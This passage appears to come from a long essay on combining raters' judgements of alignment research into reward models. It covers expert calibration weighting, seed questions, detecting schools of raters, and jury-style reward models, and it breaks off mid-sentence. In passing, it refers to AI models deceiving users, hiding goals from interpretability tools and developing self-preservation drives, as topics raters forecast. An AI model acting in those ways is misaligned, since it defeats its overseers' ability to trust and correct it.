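In practice, raters rarely state the reasons for their scores. A score of 2 out of 5 for a theorem could mean that its proof has a gap, that its assumptions don't hold for real AI systems, that the problem is unimportant, or that the rater finds this kind of mathematics dull. A gap in the proof is a fact that others can check, while the rater's boredom probably shouldn't affect the reward at all.

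How important a rater thinks a paper is depends on both facts and values. Raters may disagree about whether future systems are likely to deceive their developers, which is a question of fact even if nobody can answer it yet. They may also disagree about values, such as how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk. Two raters could agree on every probability and still rank the same papers differently, because one cares mainly about human extinction and the other gives more weight to harms that AI is already causing.

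Some ratings may express neither a preference nor a judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues point to sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from cues in the question. They argue that researchers should check for such answers before deciding how to combine them. Asking the same rater about the same paper a few weeks later would be a simple test.

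Schools may also mean different things by "aligned". One rater may mean that a model does what its user intends, while another may mean that it has good values and so would refuse some of the user's requests. These raters could disagree about whether a method makes models more aligned without disagreeing about any fact. A majority vote would then combine answers to two different questions, and Condorcet's theorem would not apply until someone specified which question the raters were answering.

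A developer can make the question more specific, for example by asking whether the work "lowers the rate at which the model deceives its users". The answer is then factual, but someone still has to choose which property to reward. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* argues that where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard exists, raters' answers can't serve as evidence. Either the developer decides openly, or people with some authority to represent the public do.

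### Whether splitting the questions works

It may be impossible to treat research ratings purely as judgements of fact. Raters' values influence their scores, the key terms are ambiguous, and many of the answers may come too late to be useful. Even for well-defined questions, List and Pettit's theorem rules out a perfect method of combining judgements.

The theorem is the weakest part of this case, because committees manage to reach consistent verdicts by giving up one of its conditions. The other difficulties are serious, but they apply much more to some questions than to others. A developer could therefore split a rating into parts and combine each part in its own way:

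| Question for raters | Kind of answer | How to combine the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Would the result hold if someone repeated the experiment? | Fact that a test can settle | Give accurate raters more weight |
| Does the model system resemble the real danger? | Fact that may stay unknown for years | Discount raters who share the same errors |
| How much delay is this reduction in risk worth? | Value | Give the people affected an equal say |
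| Do you enjoy this kind of paper? | Taste | Leave it out |

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recommends this kind of split for AI training in general, and cites experiments in which separate ratings for each aspect of an answer worked better than one overall rating. But the developer still has to decide how much each part counts towards the final reward, and that decision also depends partly on values.

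Raters' answers to separate questions may also influence each other. Like Mahoney's psychology referees, alignment raters might call an experiment unsound because they dislike its conclusion. A developer could reduce this bias by having raters judge the methods before they see the results.

Some parts will still be hard to judge, such as how much an experiment on a model organism reveals about a more advanced system. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, though they consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment. This is most likely for questions like the first in the table. Repeating an experiment may take only weeks, and the result shows which raters were right.

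## Weighting raters by their record of correct predictions

A developer who wants to give accurate raters more weight must first identify them, usually by asking seed questions, whose answers the developer knows or will soon learn but the raters don't know. The best-known method for turning raters' answers into weights is the "classical model", which Roger Cooke set out in a 1991 book. Risk analysts have used it on nuclear safety, food-borne disease, melting ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat, according to *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020).

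### How the classical model works

Each seed question asks for a number, such as the percentage of conversations in which a newly trained model will deceive its user. A rater gives three estimates. The rater should think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below the lowest, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one and a 95% chance of falling below the highest. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain how the analyst turns these estimates into a weight:

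1. Count how many true values fall below a rater's lowest estimate, between the lowest and the middle, between the middle and the highest, and above the highest. Over many questions, a well-calibrated rater's shares should be 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
2. Measure how far the observed shares s are from these expected shares p. With N seed questions, and the sum running over the four bins,

   T = 2N × sum of s × ln(s/p)

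3. Find the probability that a perfectly calibrated rater would get a T at least this large by luck. This p-value, from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, is the rater's calibration score.
4. Compute an information score, which is higher the more a rater's estimates concentrate probability in a small part of the possible range.
5. Multiply the two scores to get the weight, but set it to zero if calibration is below a cut-off. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one whose weighted pool of raters scores best on the seeds.

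Suppose two raters answer ten seed questions. For the first rater, the four bins contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values. T is about 0.9 and the calibration score is 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions. For the second rater, the counts are 4, 2, 1 and 3, so seven of the ten true values fall outside the rater's ranges, which should have contained nine of them. T is about 21 and the calibration score is 0.0001. If the two raters are equally informative, the first gets more than 8,000 times the weight of the second.

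A higher information score can't make up for such a gap in calibration. On a question with answers from 0 to 100, estimates of 40, 50 and 60 have an information score of 1.14, and estimates of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55. Among 322 experts in older studies, information scores ranged only from 0.25 to 3.81, while calibration scores differed by many orders of magnitude. Most of these experts were overconfident or otherwise badly calibrated, and 73% had calibration scores below 0.05.

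Differences between good calibration scores mean much less. Hanea and Nane describe two experts whose answers differed only in that four of the first expert's middle estimates were exactly right. An exact hit counts in the lower bin, so the more accurate expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83.

Analysts normally use the weights to average experts' forecasts. To apply them to research ratings, a developer could multiply the loss on each comparison by the weight of the rater who made it. The second rater's opinions would then have almost no effect on the reward model.

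### Whether the weights work on new questions

Performance weights will look good on the seed questions used to set them. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested whether they also work on other questions by removing one seed question at a time and predicting its answer with weights set on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily have been luck.

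*Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) answered that this test is biased, because removing a question raises the weight of whoever answered it badly. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) illustrates the bias with a coin that lands heads exactly half the time. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and the other at 20%, so they deserve equal weight. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pooled probability of the removed tail is 32% instead of 50%.

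Later tests set the weights on one group of seeds and scored them on the others:

| Test | Comparisons | Wins for performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cooke, 2008 | 26 half-splits from 13 studies | 20 |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, 2014 | 62 studies | 45 |
| Colson and Cooke, 2017 | 33 studies | 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues, 2020 | 49 studies, including most of the previous 33 | 42 |

Cooke co-wrote most of this evidence, but the weighted pools beat equal weights too consistently for it to be chance. The measure of success is more debatable. The tests compare calibration multiplied by information, and the weighted pools' advantage came from information. In the 49 studies, their average calibration score on new questions was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. A safety team that fears overconfidence might not want to give up calibration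 for information.

For single best guesses, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' middle estimates gave errors 1.65 times as large as the weighted pool's and 1.46 times as large as those of a pool that combined the experts' full ranges with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were, since the equal-weight pool's errors were only about 13% larger than the weighted pool's.

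Some of the differences between experts seem to reflect skill rather than luck. In *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?*, Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021) took 44 panels and made 1,000 scrambled versions of each by shuffling the answers to every question among its members. If the differences were only luck, a real panel's average calibration should beat a scrambled panel's about half the time. For 33 of the 44 panels, it did so at least 80% of the time. This shows that skill persists across a panel's questions, which are all on related subjects, but it doesn't show that skill persists when the subject changes.

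Recent work with AI models suggests that weights help most when raters differ widely in ability. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, weighted models by the probabilities they gave to the right answers on seed questions in each subject. On a hard multiple-choice test, this raised the combined accuracy of three similar leading models from 86.0% under equal weights to 88.0%. With four more models of mixed quality, it raised accuracy from 83.8% to 87.8%. The best model alone scored 88.0% in the second comparison, so the weights mainly kept the weaker models from lowering the panel's accuracy.

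### Calibration is not the same as telling good work from bad

Cooke's model gives more weight to raters who know how uncertain they are, but a reward model mostly needs correct judgments of which of two papers is better. These two skills can differ widely, as in an example Cooke uses to defend calibration. Two forecasters each give the chance of rain on 1,000 days. When the first says 15%, it rains 15% of the time, and the same holds for every other figure. The second gives a chance between 5% and 45% on every dry day and between 55% and 95% on every rainy day.

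The second forecaster is on the right side of 50% every day, and so is the better guide for anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, although Cooke fairly calls the percentages wildly inaccurate. A developer choosing raters is in much the same position as the person with the umbrella. Zheng and Zhang's method would give the second forecaster more weight, because it scores the probability given to each right answer. With their standard setting, a rater's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of those probabilities. A rater who always gives the right answer 80% therefore gets twice the weight of one who always gives it 40%, a far smaller ratio than Cooke's 8,000 to 1.

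Clemen also asked whether Cooke's weights encourage honest answers to each question, and they don't always. A rater who knows nothing could get a perfect calibration score on 20 seeds about percentages by putting the lowest estimate near 100 once, putting the highest near 0 once, and arranging the other 18 so that nine true values are sure to fall on each side of the middle estimate. An analyst would probably notice such strange answers, but subtler versions might go unnoticed.

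### What alignment research can use as seeds

Hanea and Nane prefer seeds about future results in the same subject as the real questions. Known results from a neighbouring subject are their last resort. They also want seeds in the same format as the real questions, since skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another. Alignment research could supply several kinds:

| Source | Example | Wait for an answer | Main weakness |
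|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments not yet run | How much will this method reduce deception on a new benchmark? | Days or weeks | Mostly covers empirical work |
| Replications | How large an effect will a second team find? | Weeks or months | Tests whether a result holds, not whether it matters |
| Results after an AI rater's training data end | Which of these two methods worked better? | None | Human raters may have read the papers |
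| Dated forecasts | Will a company find a deployed model hiding its goals by 2030? | Years | Too few answers |

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing research agents on results from after the model's knowledge cutoff, because these include hard judgements with known answers. Unpublished results could be used to test human raters in the same way.

There should be enough seeds of the first kind. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15, and when AI agents test methods against a benchmark, every attempt produces a number. But many of those numbers would share a cause. If 20 seeds all concern the same small model, and that model turns out to be unusually easy to train out of deception, a well-calibrated rater could be wrong on most of them for that one reason.

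In simulations by Calleo (2026, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*), dependence between seeds led the standard test to reject up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. Calleo also found that in three real social-science studies, 18 to 21 seeds carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25 in Calleo's model, even thousands of them are worth fewer than 15 independent seeds. A developer would therefore do better to draw seeds from different models, methods and laboratories than to keep adding seeds of the same kind.

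Seeds are also useless if none of the raters can answer them. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked experts which of two published research ideas had performed better on benchmarks. In natural language processing, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance, while a language model trained for the task was right 64.4% of the time. If alignment raters do as badly, differences in their seed scores will be mostly luck. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights improved the combined score by an average of 54% when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, but by only 14% when it was below.

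### What one famous bet shows

Dated forecasts are attractive because rival researchers sometimes make them in public. In 2021 and 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two alignment researchers with very different views of how AI would progress, compared predictions about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by the 2025 contest, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

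Yudkowsky won, but the result is weak evidence. If his figure is taken as 16%, he gave the outcome twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 67% to 33%. If no AI had won gold, the same person should have favoured Christiano by only 52% to 48%. It would take seven independent questions like this one, all won by the same man, to get from 50% to 99%.

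Even that confidence would apply only to someone's forecasts of AI progress. Someone can be right that AI will soon be good at mathematics and wrong about whether interpretability will make it safe. The bet also involved only two people, neither of whom represented a whole school.

### Seeds that favour one school

The table of possible seeds is skewed toward empirical research, which produces most of the results that arrive within weeks. Suppose a developer uses only such results to weight the example pool, and each empirical rater gets a weight of 0.5, each interpretability researcher 0.2 and each theorist 0.05. The empirical school's share of the total weight rises from 50% to 78%, and the theorists' share falls from 20% to 3%. With equal weights, the mixed paper had the highest Borda count, 20 to the benchmark experiment's 18. With the new weights, scaled to the same total, the benchmark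 experiment wins by 25 to 20, so the developer has changed the research agenda by scoring raters only on one school's questions.

The empirical raters' record of correct predictions would justify their influence if their skill carried over to the questions that matter most, such as whether a method will still work on systems much more capable than people. Hanea and Nane say that researchers don't yet know how well experts can extrapolate even to adjacent subjects. They also cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Combining many related experiments into one safety assessment requires judging that dependence.

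Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar problem for AI agents. A developer could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it would then be good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent has learned only about the tests. The same is true of a human rater who predicts the results well. The developer also can't check directly whether the skill carries over to superhuman systems, because no one has the answers yet.

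If each school proposed an equal number of seeds, that would remove the most obvious unfairness. Interpretability researchers could ask how much of a behaviour will survive when someone removes a particular circuit, and theorists could ask whether anyone will prove or refute a conjecture within six months. Hanea and Nane warn against mixing numerical and yes-or-no seeds in Cooke's model, so the theorists' questions would need a separate score. The developer could score raters only on the other schools' questions, both to stop schools from writing questions that only their own members can answer and because a theorist who predicts experiments better than the experimenters do would be hard to dismiss.

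Another option is to give each rater a separate weight for each subject. Zheng and Zhang's seven-model panel scored 87.8% this way, slightly better than the 87.0% it scored with one overall weight per model. With three kinds of alignment research and 15 seed questions for each, every rater would have to answer 45 questions, which is about a day's work, judging by the workshops Hanea and Nane describe.

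Neither remedy produces seeds about superhuman systems. A partial test is to set weights using questions from several years ago, then check whether the raters with the highest weights were right about today's more capable models. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar experiment for AI agents, using older models with earlier knowledge cutoffs. If the old weights fail that test, there is little reason to trust new weights across a bigger jump in capability. For now, seed weights are safest on questions that resemble the seeds, such as whether a result will replicate, and shouldn't be used to decide which problems are important.

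### Methods that need no answer key

For questions that nobody can answer yet, some methods are designed to find the best-informed raters from the pattern of answers alone. The best-known is the "surprisingly popular" rule, which Dražen Prelec and colleagues published in 2017. Each rater gives an answer and guesses how many others will give the same one. The rule picks the answer that is more common than the raters predicted.

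For example, ten raters judge whether a model's deception will return after further training. Four say "yes" and six say "no", but on average they expected only 20% to say "yes". "Yes" is surprisingly popular, so the rule picks it over the majority's answer. The idea is that people who know something unusual also know that most others don't, while people without that knowledge expect nearly everyone to agree with them.

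The rule assumes that raters share the same background beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen, but rival schools also differ in those beliefs. Suppose the two theorists in the example pool say yes because theorists always do. If everyone knows this and predicts that 20% of the pool will say yes, yes is exactly as popular as expected and the rule gives no answer. If the other eight forget about the theorists and predict 5%, while the theorists still predict 20%, the average prediction is 8% and yes wins, whether or not it is true. The rule can therefore favor a school's answer because other raters overlooked that school, even when the school knows nothing they don't.

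Statistical methods that estimate each rater's accuracy from agreement with the others have the opposite bias. They usually assume that raters make independent errors, so five empirical raters who always agree will appear accurate. A third approach checks whether raters contradict themselves, for instance by giving a higher probability to "this method works on large and small models" than to "it works on small models". This check doesn't depend on the size of a rater's school, but a school's views can be consistent and still wrong.

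## Finding schools in the pattern of ratings

A developer who wants to discount the errors that members of a school share, or to protect a small school from a large one, has to know which raters belong to the same school. What researchers say about themselves is a poor guide to how they rate, so the developer can't rely on simply asking them.

For one thing, many researchers work in several schools at once. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, sorted alignment papers and forum posts by their text. A language model turned each title and abstract into 768 numbers, and a standard clustering method divided the texts into five groups, which the researchers then named:

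| Cluster | Texts | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Formal and conceptual groundwork |
| Value alignment | 670 | Learning what people want and stopping AI from acting against it |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models |
| Agent alignment | 567 | Systems that act in an environment |
| AI governance | 383 | Politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI |

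Stuart Armstrong was among the five most prolific authors in four of these clusters, and Paul Christiano in two. The clusters also describe what people write, but someone who writes theory may still rate experiments highly.

Labels also go out of date quickly. In 2022 it made sense to separate language models from agents, but language models now work as agents, so the distinction between the third and fourth clusters has mostly disappeared. The five labels also leave out interpretability, scalable oversight and control, which are among the field's main subjects today. A researcher's employer is no better a guide to their views, because someone who doubts that experiments on current models will matter may still run them if that was the job available.

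Even a detailed account of someone's standards may not help. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, adjusted a small language model to imitate nine experts who had scored business proposals. Adding an expert's stated criteria to a description of their background made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine. The experts wrote down their criteria after scoring, so the criteria may partly be rationalisation, and a larger model might have made better use of them. Still, the result is a reason to trust experts' scores over their descriptions of their standards.

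A latent school is a group that a developer infers from who agrees with whom, whatever affiliation the raters declare.

### Grouping raters who agree

The simplest method starts from a table with a row for each rater and a column for each comparison. In the example pool, members of the same school always agree. Across schools, they agree on some of the six comparisons:

| | Empirical | Interpretability | Theory |
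|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 100% | 50% | 17% |
| Interpretability | 50% | 100% | 33% |
| Theory | 17% | 33% | 100% |

A developer who saw only the ten raters' answers could find all three schools by grouping raters who always agree. But if 50% agreement were enough to join a group, the empirical and interpretability raters would merge into one school of eight. The number of schools therefore depends partly on how much disagreement the developer tolerates within a school.

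Real raters seldom compare the same pairs of papers, so *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) groups them by net wins, which are how often each paper won in a rater's comparisons minus how often it lost. An empirical rater in the example pool has net wins of +3 for the benchmark experiment, +1 for the mixed paper, −1 for the circuit study and −3 for the theorem. With 100 papers there are 4,950 possible pairs but only 100 of these counts, so two raters who compared different pairs can still have similar counts. The method can also tolerate a few mistakes, because putting a few raters in the wrong group barely changes the scores fitted to each group.

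Factor analysis places raters along a few underlying dimensions instead of sorting them into groups, so it can represent a rater halfway between two schools. David Bourget and David Chalmers used it in a survey, published in 2014, that asked philosophers about 30 disputed questions. They found that a few dimensions predicted much of the variation in the answers. Nobody appears to have done the same with ratings of alignment research.

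The correlations between raters can suggest how many schools there are. Each eigenvalue of the correlation matrix measures how much of the variation one underlying pattern accounts for. Suppose ten raters form two schools of five, with correlations of 0.6 within a school and 0.1 between schools. The two largest eigenvalues are 3.9 and 2.9, and the other eight are 0.4, so two patterns stand out. If the ten raters formed one school with the same average correlation, 0.32, the largest eigenvalue would be 3.9 and the other nine would be 0.7. As *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) points out, this test assumes that few scores are missing. Many probably will be missing when a paper takes hours to judge.

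### Fitting groups and rewards together

A mixture model estimates the groups and their tastes at the same time. In the version in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), the developer chooses the number of groups, gives each a rough reward model, and then alternates two steps:

1. Assign each rater to the group whose reward model best predicts that rater's choices.
2. Refit each group's reward model to the ratings of its current members.

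The process ends when raters stop changing groups. Suppose a rater has made ten choices, and one group's reward model gave each a probability of 70% while the other's gave each 50%. The ten choices are then 1.4¹⁰, or about 29, times as probable under the first model. A developer who started at 50% should now be 97% sure that the rater belongs to the first group. After only two choices, the figure would be 66%. If it is still near 50% after many choices, the rater may fall between the two groups or fit neither.

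*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) presents this kind of clustering as a compromise between a separate reward model for each person, which would be impractical, and a single model for everyone, which would fit badly.

In theory, the true groups can usually be recovered from the ratings. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that if there are exactly two groups and each follows the Bradley–Terry formula, the data determine both sets of scores except in rare special cases. But a real pool may contain three schools or none, and a developer who fits a two-group model will get two groups in either case. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016), which covers a related model for longer rankings, warns readers to be very careful when interpreting the fitted numbers.

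### Several truths, or one truth and some errors

Cultural consensus theory was designed for researchers who want to know what a group believes but have no answer key. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, describe a version that allows several "truths", one for each group. After a conversion that removes the ends of the rating scale, the model is

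rating = scale × (the group's answer + error) + shift

Each rater has their own scale and shift. The typical size of the error is the item's difficulty divided by the rater's competence.

Suppose a school's shared view puts three papers at 1, 0 and −1. Leaving errors aside, a member with a scale of 1 and no shift gives those ratings. A strict member with a shift of −1 gives 0, −1 and −2, and a cautious member with a scale of 0.5 gives 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The three sets of ratings differ, but they can all fit the same school in the model.

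"Truth" here means only what the group agrees on, and competence means closeness to that agreement. A theorist who noticed a mistake every other theorist had missed would therefore look less competent. Gürkan and Suchow extended the theory to predict a group's view of items its members have never rated. They tested this on judgements about hazards, food, leadership, faces and humour, but not on research.

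The model that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979 assumes that each item has one true answer and estimates how often each rater gets it right, so it treats any dissent as error. Suppose ten raters answer 20 yes-or-no questions about which papers advance alignment, and the same two theorists vote against the other eight every time. A Dawid–Skene model would estimate that the eight are nearly always right and the two nearly always wrong. It would then count a theorist's "no" as evidence for "yes". A model that allows two true answers per item would group the raters into two schools.

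AI developers often make the Dawid–Skene assumption without using the model. *DMoERM* (2024), for example, cites agreement rates of 60–75% between raters and treats the disagreement as noise. The assumption is reasonable for questions of fact, such as whether test data leaked into an experiment's training data, but much less so for the question of which problems matter. A developer who has split ratings into separate questions could use a Dawid–Skene model for the factual ones and allow more than one right answer about which problems matter.

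### What anonymous ratings hide

All these methods for finding schools work only if the developer knows which ratings came from the same person. Suppose half the raters prefer experiment A to theorem B, and half prefer experiment C to theorem D. If the same people prefer both experiments, 50% of raters choose A and C, and the pool looks like two schools. If the two choices are unrelated, only 25% choose both. Without a record of who made each choice, the developer sees two even splits in either case.

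If each rater makes only one comparison, indifferent raters look the same as raters split evenly between opposing strong views. Halpern and colleagues survey theorems showing that two comparisons per rater can distinguish these cases under certain conditions. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves this for raters whose preferences are weights on features of the text. One comparison each reveals the average weights but not how widely they vary, while two reveal the whole distribution, including any clusters in it. One comparison each is also enough if raters answer only when their preference is strong.

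These results assume that the developer can sample from a very large population and ask about any combination of features. With only ten alignment researchers, each would have to make far more than two comparisons. Ge and colleagues also note that the people who collect preference data typically don't record who gave each answer. That would be easy to change by using a random code in place of each rater's name, since *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that linking two choices by the same person is enough to estimate how much preferences vary.

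Asking the same question twice gives different information. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that an even split on one pair of papers can have quite different causes:

| Cause of the split | Two raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees | Answers "can't say" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone finds it a close call | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer each paper | 50% | 0% | 0% |
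| Nobody has a view | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The gap between how often two raters disagree and how often one rater disagrees with their own earlier answer measures lasting differences between people. For example, half the raters might prefer each of two papers, with everyone picking their own favourite 90% of the time. Two raters would then disagree 50% of the time, and a single rater would disagree with their own earlier answer 18% of the time, a gap of 32 points. Repeating a question can't distinguish a rater who finds the papers close from one who has no view, so raters also need a way to abstain.

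Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data, using 512 ordinary answers per question and up to 64 repeats. No alignment project could collect that many for one pair of papers, so a developer would have to average over many pairs. If the repeats come too soon, raters who remember their first answer will look too consistent, but a long wait gives them time to change their minds. When Lin and colleagues had experts score proposals again after about three months, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. Those percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so the true rate of change is uncertain.

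### How much raters must overlap

Raters also have to judge some of the same papers. If two raters share n independent comparisons and agree on a fraction p of them, the standard error of their agreement rate is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 40 shared comparisons, the standard error of an agreement rate near 50% is about 8 percentage points. Suppose a rater agrees with one colleague 80% of the time and with another 45% of the time. The difference of 35 points is about 3.5 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. A difference between 60% and 50% is smaller than its standard error of 11 points. The rater would need about 200 shared comparisons with each colleague for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

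Existing studies have much less overlap. Any two of the ten researchers in Baig and colleagues' study shared six prompts on average. With three proposals per prompt, each pair's agreement rate rests on about 18 comparisons and has a standard error of about 13 points. The overall agreement rate of 53% doesn't show whether the ten had latent schools. It would result from two groups of five that agreed 80% of the time internally and 31% of the time with each other, but also from ten people with unrelated tastes who agreed slightly more often than chance.

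Having everyone rank the same 20 papers would create overlap with less reading. The 190 comparisons in such a ranking are not independent, but the agreement between two unrelated rankings has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Getting the same standard error from independent comparisons would take 40 pairs, or 80 papers to read.

### What surveys of opinion add

Opinions are easier to collect than ratings. In 2026 CaML, a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, asked a panel of 14 researchers how far they agreed with 14 statements about alignment. It then put those statements and one more to the wider community, which cast 1,444 votes. One statement was that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. Among community voters, 84% agreed, while the panel was divided, averaging +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5. Someone's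 answer could plausibly affect how they rate a circuit study.

CaML published averages and spreads but did not look for groups of people who answered alike. With only 14 statements, the correlation between two panellists' answers would have a standard error of about 0.28, so only strong similarities would be detectable. The panel also probably cared more about animals and risks of extreme suffering than most alignment researchers do.

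Ambiguous wording can also mislead a clustering method. One statement in CaML's poll said that animal suffering "will not persist" after the arrival of very advanced AI. Some commenters took this to mean that suffering would fall to zero, but CaML meant that it would become far rarer. People who read a statement the same way will tend to agree with each other, so the method could mistake them for a school.

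Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for patterns in a survey of 111 AI experts and found two sets of beliefs. People who thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals also tended to think that developers could always turn them off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. But only about 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, so this is mainly a division between alignment researchers and the rest of AI, and it is little evidence of how alignment researchers differ among themselves.

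### Whether a cluster is really a school

Raters can agree for reasons other than shared assumptions about alignment. Similar strictness is the easiest reason to rule out. Suppose Ana scores three papers 5, 4 and 3, Ben scores them 3, 2 and 1, and Carla scores them 3, 4 and 5. A method that compares raw scores puts Ana closer to Carla than to Ben, even though Ana and Ben rank the papers in the same order and Carla ranks them in the opposite order. Subtracting each rater's average, or using comparisons between papers instead of scores, fixes this. If a cluster then disappears, its members shared only a habit of scoring high or low.

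Knowledge is harder to separate from belief. In Field's survey, the experts who worried least about AI risk were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. They might have worried more if they had read more, or they might have read little because they weren't worried. With research ratings, a developer could test whether knowledge explains the clusters by giving every rater the same expert notes on a paper's methods and known flaws, then asking them to rate it again. If the clusters' ratings converge, the raters differed mainly in what they knew; if not, they probably disagree about what matters.

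Friendship should affect ratings less than in ordinary peer review, because a paper by a research agent has no human author to favour. But friends may discuss the papers before rating them, or follow the opinions of the same senior colleague. Private rating prevents the discussion. To test for a colleague's influence, the developer could check whether members of a cluster who have never worked together agree as often as those who have. This check would not be conclusive, because people also choose collaborators who think as they do.

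Chance can produce convincing clusters in a small pool of raters. There are 511 ways to divide ten people into two groups, and a method that searches for the best division will find one that looks good even in random data. To check a division against chance, the developer can shuffle the answers to each comparison among the raters who made it, run the same search, and repeat this many times. A real division should fit the original data better than nearly all the divisions found in the shuffled data fit theirs.

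An easy way to check the schools found in the ratings could be to ask raters whom they expect to agree with. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers were impressively accurate at predicting the community's overall views on which research directions were promising. They might be equally good at predicting who will agree with them, though nobody has tested that.

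The most useful test of the groups is whether they predict ratings of new papers better than a pooled reward does. A developer can find the groups using half the papers and test them on the other half. If the groups don't predict better, there is no reason to give each one its own reward model.

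## Reward models that keep the schools apart

If schools predict ratings of new papers better than the pool does, a developer can stop merging their ratings into a single score. There are four main ways to do this:

| Design | Training data | Output for a paper | How an agent trains on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-school reward models | Each school's comparisons, kept separate | One score from each school | One agent per school, or one agent on a combination of the scores |
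| Model that takes the rater as input | All comparisons, with a code for the rater or school | The score a particular rater would give | One agent, on the verdict of a panel the developer chooses |
| Model that predicts a spread | All comparisons, without names | A range of scores and their probabilities | One agent, on the average or on a low or high point in the range |
| Weighted ensemble | The share of raters who prefer each paper in a pair | Several scores, each with a weight | One agent per reward, used in proportion to the weights |

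Separate scores make a difference only if the developer does something other than add them. Suppose each school in the example pool has its own reward model that gives the school's first to fourth choices 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. If the developer weights the three models by the schools' sizes and adds their scores, the mixed paper gets 3.0 and the benchmark experiment 2.8. This matches the Borda result, so an agent trained hard on this sum would write mixed papers, as it would under a pooled reward. Three agents, each trained on a different school's reward model, would instead write benchmark experiments, circuit studies and theorems, respectively.

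### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a model that takes the rater as input and lets its user decide openly whose opinions count. They used a dataset in which 17,280 people had rated the toxicity of 107,620 social media comments from 0 to 4. The model learned to predict each person's rating from the comment's text and from the person's demographic groups and earlier ratings.

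To judge a new comment, the user chooses the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men. The program draws many such juries, predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and returns the median of those averages. It also reports how often these juries reach different verdicts, and can find the smallest change in makeup that would reverse the decision. A developer could use that last feature to check whether a paper's reward depends on one extra seat for the empirical school.

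The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.81 for a version that used only raters' groups and 0.90 for a standard model that did not distinguish between raters. Groups therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement, and raters' own records accounted for the rest. A school of alignment research may well predict ratings better than race or gender does, but this result is still a reason to model individual raters within each school. When online moderators composed their own juries, the verdicts differed from the standard model's for 14% of comments.

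*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies the jury idea to reward models. It fits a few reward functions that all raters share, and describes each rater by a set of weights on them. With three such functions, a researcher halfway between the empirical and interpretability schools might have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. This method needs far fewer ratings from each person than fitting a separate model would, because only the weights differ between raters.

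Individual tastes are still hard to predict. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of how well reward models match individual users' preferences, the best general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every domain. Larger models were not reliably better, which suggests the remedy is training on personal data.

### Predicting a spread of scores

A developer with no record of who gave each rating can still look for disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts how widely raters' scores for a paper vary, and tested two versions of it.

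The mean-and-variance version gives each paper an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, and assumes that scores follow a bell curve. The predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B is

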